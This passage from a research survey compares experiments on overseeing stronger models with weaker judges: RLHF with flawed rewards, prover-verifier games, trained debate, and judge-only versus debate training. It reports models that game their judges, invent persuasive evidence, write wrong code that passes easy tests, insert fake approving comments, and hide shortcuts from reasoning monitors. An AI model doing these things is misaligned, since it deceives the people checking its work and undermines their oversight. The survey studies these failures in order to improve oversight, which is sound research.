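The researchers trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. For each story question, the model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models for this task, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments and the other on general chat preferences. A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated how people checked programs in a pilot study, where they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests each.

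After training, 35 people judged the story answers. They had three minutes for each answer and could read the story. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could write tests and run it. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| | Stories, reward from similar judgments | Stories, reward from chat preferences | Programs |
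|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. In the first column, evaluators were wrong more often than they would have been by guessing.

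The trained story model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. This code was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first of these tests, but some from the trained model passed them all. One of those passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's attempt at the same problem. The evaluators' tests missed these errors even though evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

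The models had learned to satisfy imitations of human judgment, and what they learned also worked on these real people, who had played no part in the training. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded full correctness, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. Because the training method was otherwise similar, this comparison is the study's best evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem.

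But the evaluators were probably at least as capable as these small models; they mainly lacked time. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when people check work too quickly, and gives less direct evidence about work they could never check. The programming task had open-ended output, but its reward included some ground truth because the two easy tests came from the benchmark. For stories, the reward came from human judgments, but only two answers were possible.

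A flawed signal can also hide a problem when the judge is no weaker than the model. Suppose a developer penalizes a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty by doing the task properly or by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. Training could then make openly discussed shortcuts rarer and hidden ones more common.

### Small verifiers and a large prover

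Another approach is to train a strong model to write solutions that a weaker one can check. OpenAI's Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with school maths problems. The "prover" writes solutions, and the "verifier", which in the main runs used a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, estimates whether they are correct. Each round works as follows:

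1. The verifier learns from solutions that an answer key has marked right or wrong.
2. The prover trains in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns the most for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns the most for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data. Both models then restart from their original weights.

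Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier would accept. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people given 45 seconds per solution became better at judging its work.

Even a perfect reward for final answers can produce work that people can't check, which complicates the lesson from the programming experiment. A prover rewarded only for correct answers was more accurate than one also trained to keep its solutions readable, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately and more slowly. Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy lost by keeping solutions readable a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by leaving the model that solves the problem unchanged and training a second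 model to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easier to check. It reports better readability without a loss of accuracy, but it has not yet measured readability in a study with people.

The main experiment doesn't test imperfect oversight, because it uses correct answers to train both the verifier and the prover. In a side experiment that comes closer, Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover by rewarding it only for convincing the verifier, until its accuracy fell below 20%. They then labelled its solutions with the answer key, retrained the verifier on a mixture that included them, and repeated the process.

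In later rounds, the prover generally took longer to collapse. Among verifiers with up to a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, larger ones needed fewer rounds before they could withstand 8,000 training steps. So a much smaller judge can become hard to fool, at least on school maths, if someone can reliably label the tricks that have fooled it. People overseeing work they can't check would have no answer key for this labelling. The side experiment also didn't show that the solutions became easier for people to judge, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part came from a pilot study with design flaws.

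### Training models to debate

The debaters in the previous section were only prompted. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to win debates against copies of itself. Each debater argued for one of two fixed answers to a question about a short story, and the judge could read only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted.

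The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts in earlier debates. A speech earned a higher reward if the judge ended up more confident in the speaker's side. The debaters' reward did not depend on the answer key.

Training made the debaters more persuasive and the judge 4 percentage points more accurate. Training a consultant instead also made it more persuasive, but did not make the judge more accurate.

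After training, the debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words. The consultant quoted less, and almost all the quotations in its second speech repeated ones from its first. Success with the trained judge also predicted success with GPT-4o, which was not used in training, more strongly for debaters (a correlation of 0.98) than for consultants (0.51). This suggests that the consultants had learned more about the particular judge's weaknesses.

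Rebuttals seem to have contributed little. Averaged over training, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. The judge was just as accurate after one-round debates, where neither side could reply, as after two-round debates. Most of the benefit probably came from seeing the evidence for both answers.

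The study shows that training against a judge doesn't have to make the judge less accurate. But the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, is a more capable model than the 8B debaters and was weaker only in what it could read. The researchers also measured the judge's choice between two answers, so the result doesn't show whether the debater became better at answering questions itself.

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use debate to improve a weak supervisor. Strong models debate each example, and a small model learns the task from correct labels, as in the 2023 experiment, but with the debate as context. The small model then labels new data for a strong student. On OpenAI's language benchmarks, this works better than ordinary weak supervision, and combining several weak models helps further. The student only learns to choose labels, so it never writes anything that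 could mislead the supervisor.

### A stronger model trained on a weaker judge's verdicts

The 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind comes closest to training a strong generator under weak oversight. The generator was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The generator wrote solutions to problems like those in the AIME maths competition. For each solution, the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the share of favourable votes was the reward.

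In the debate version, a copy of the generator wrote a critique before the judge voted. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the generator earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. Both roles trained the same weights. The answer key measured accuracy but did not affect the reward, except in a separate run that used correct answers to estimate the ceiling.

| | Accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
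|---|---|---|
| Judge solving the problems itself | 66.7% | – |
| Generator, judge's verdicts alone | 72.6% at its peak | Fell while the reward kept rising |
| Generator, debate | 74.7% at its peak | Stayed near the peak |
| Generator, correct answers | 77.3% at its peak | Levelled off |

The generator started slightly below the judge's 66.7%, and training on the judge's verdicts alone was enough to make it better at the task than the judge. Under the PGR formula from the 2023 experiment, peak performance corresponds to about 0.56 for the judge alone and 0.76 for debate. Kenton and colleagues report that debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge-only peak and the ceiling.

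The 2-point difference between the peaks is small, and the researchers note that their statistics overstate its certainty. What happened after the peaks matters more, because without an answer key nobody could have known to stop the judge-only run at 72.6%, whereas the debate run could continue without losing much.

The judge-only generator learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or an approving critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The generator also adopted a more authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its checking became more superficial.

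With a critic, the generator did not develop the same habits, although it still took mathematical shortcuts. The critic was prompted to confirm correct solutions, but its reward favoured objections, and late in training it rarely accepted a solution as correct. It found real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled about the wording of problems.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The generator trained against the judge alone fooled it sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting the generator answer the critic helped more, bringing accuracy close to that of the normal judge with a critic. The result is promising, but the debates were not very honest. The critic often invented quotations in the version without a reply, and the generator used capital letters and accusations when it could reply.

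The critic can also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew long and it won almost every time. The researchers then penalized critiques that exceeded a limit of 50 to 150 words. They think that a critic will exploit the judge unless the rules restrict it, and that the word limit may stop it from explaining subtle mistakes.

Some simpler changes failed. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking. Making the generator write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and its accuracy eventually fell further. Using a frozen model as the critic worked no better than having no critic, so the critic apparently has to learn along with the generator.

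### What separates the failures from the successes?

A plausible explanation is that training reinforces whatever most easily raises approval. Suppose a generator solves 70% of problems, and the judge approves 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones, so overall approval is 69%. Learning to solve 75% of problems would raise approval by 3.5 points, while learning a trick that gets 60% of wrong solutions approved would raise it by 12 points.

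Once the generator has learned the trick, solving another 5% of the problems adds only 1.5 points, because the judge now approves wrong solutions nearly as often as right ones. But if a critic exposes the trick often enough that the judge approves only 30% of wrong solutions, the trick adds 3 points, slightly less than solving more problems. A critic can therefore make solving more problems the better way to gain points without catching every trick.

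A generator may also learn to trick the judge more easily than it learns to solve problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the data, learning to please the judge carried over to new problems better than learning to solve them did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to each question. If so, training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could affect the generator's behaviour on many others.

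This account fits the other experiments fairly well. The programming model that misled people had a reward that depended only on two easy tests, and nothing in training exposed the errors those tests missed. The small verifiers in OpenAI's side experiment became harder to fool because an answer key supplied examples of each new trick. Arnesen's debaters, unlike the consultants, faced an opponent during training. But these studies also differ in their models, tasks and amounts of training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of an opponent. The 2026 experiment isolates it better because its judge-only and debate runs used the same generator and judge.

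A less accurate judge doesn't always produce a worse generator. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work in which the generator's accuracy rose even as the critic misled the judge with false objections. In one of their own tests, they told the critic to mislead a weakened judge. The judge's verdicts got worse, but the generator improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic. A judge that rejects a correct solution wastes some of the training signal, which does less harm than approving a wrong solution and teaching the generator to repeat it.

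It is unclear how much of this applies outside maths. A judge can in principle solve a maths problem and compare the answers, and the judge in the 2026 experiment could do so about two times in three. A judge can't check a research plan or a summary of a very long document this way. A critic can still point to a missing fact in a summary, but if the dispute is about which facts matter, the judge may find it hard to tell persuasive writing from good judgment. Kenton and colleagues list such tasks as future work.

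| Study | 1. No ground truth in training | 2. Weights change | 3. Model better than overseer | 4. Open-ended output | 5. Reliable score, with both comparisons | 6. Human-like errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Not met: the gold model supplies the labels and defines quality | Met with reinforcement learning, not with best-of-n | Not shown: the gold model stands in for people | Met | Partly met: the gold model scores the results, but there is no strong ceiling | Not met: the labels contain no errors |
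| Wen and colleagues | Met for stories; partly met for programs, where two real tests supply the reward | Met | Not shown: the evaluators mainly lack time | Met for programs; partly met for stories | Mostly met: training on full correctness gives a ceiling, and the starting model is the only baseline | Mostly met: the rewards come from human judgments or imitate human checks |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Not met: correct answers train the verifier and, in the main version, the prover | Met | Met: the verifier is usually far smaller | Partly met: free solutions, but fixed final answers | Mostly met: training on correct answers gives a ceiling, and the starting model is the only baseline | Not met: models do the judging |
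| Arnesen and colleagues | Met for the debaters | Met | Not met: the judge only lacks the story | Not met: there are two fixed answers | Partly met: an answer key scores the judge, but not answers of the debaters' own | Partly met: a model trained on human verdicts does the judging |
| Lang and colleagues | Met for the student, which trains on weak labels | Met | Met | Not met: the student chooses labels | Partly met: correct labels score the student, but prompting is not the main comparison | Not met: a small model supplies the labels |
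| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Mostly met: the judge supplies the reward, but the answer key identifies the peak | Met | Met after a little training | Partly met: free solutions, but only the final answer counts | Mostly met: there is a ceiling, and the starting model is the only baseline | Not met: a related model does the judging |
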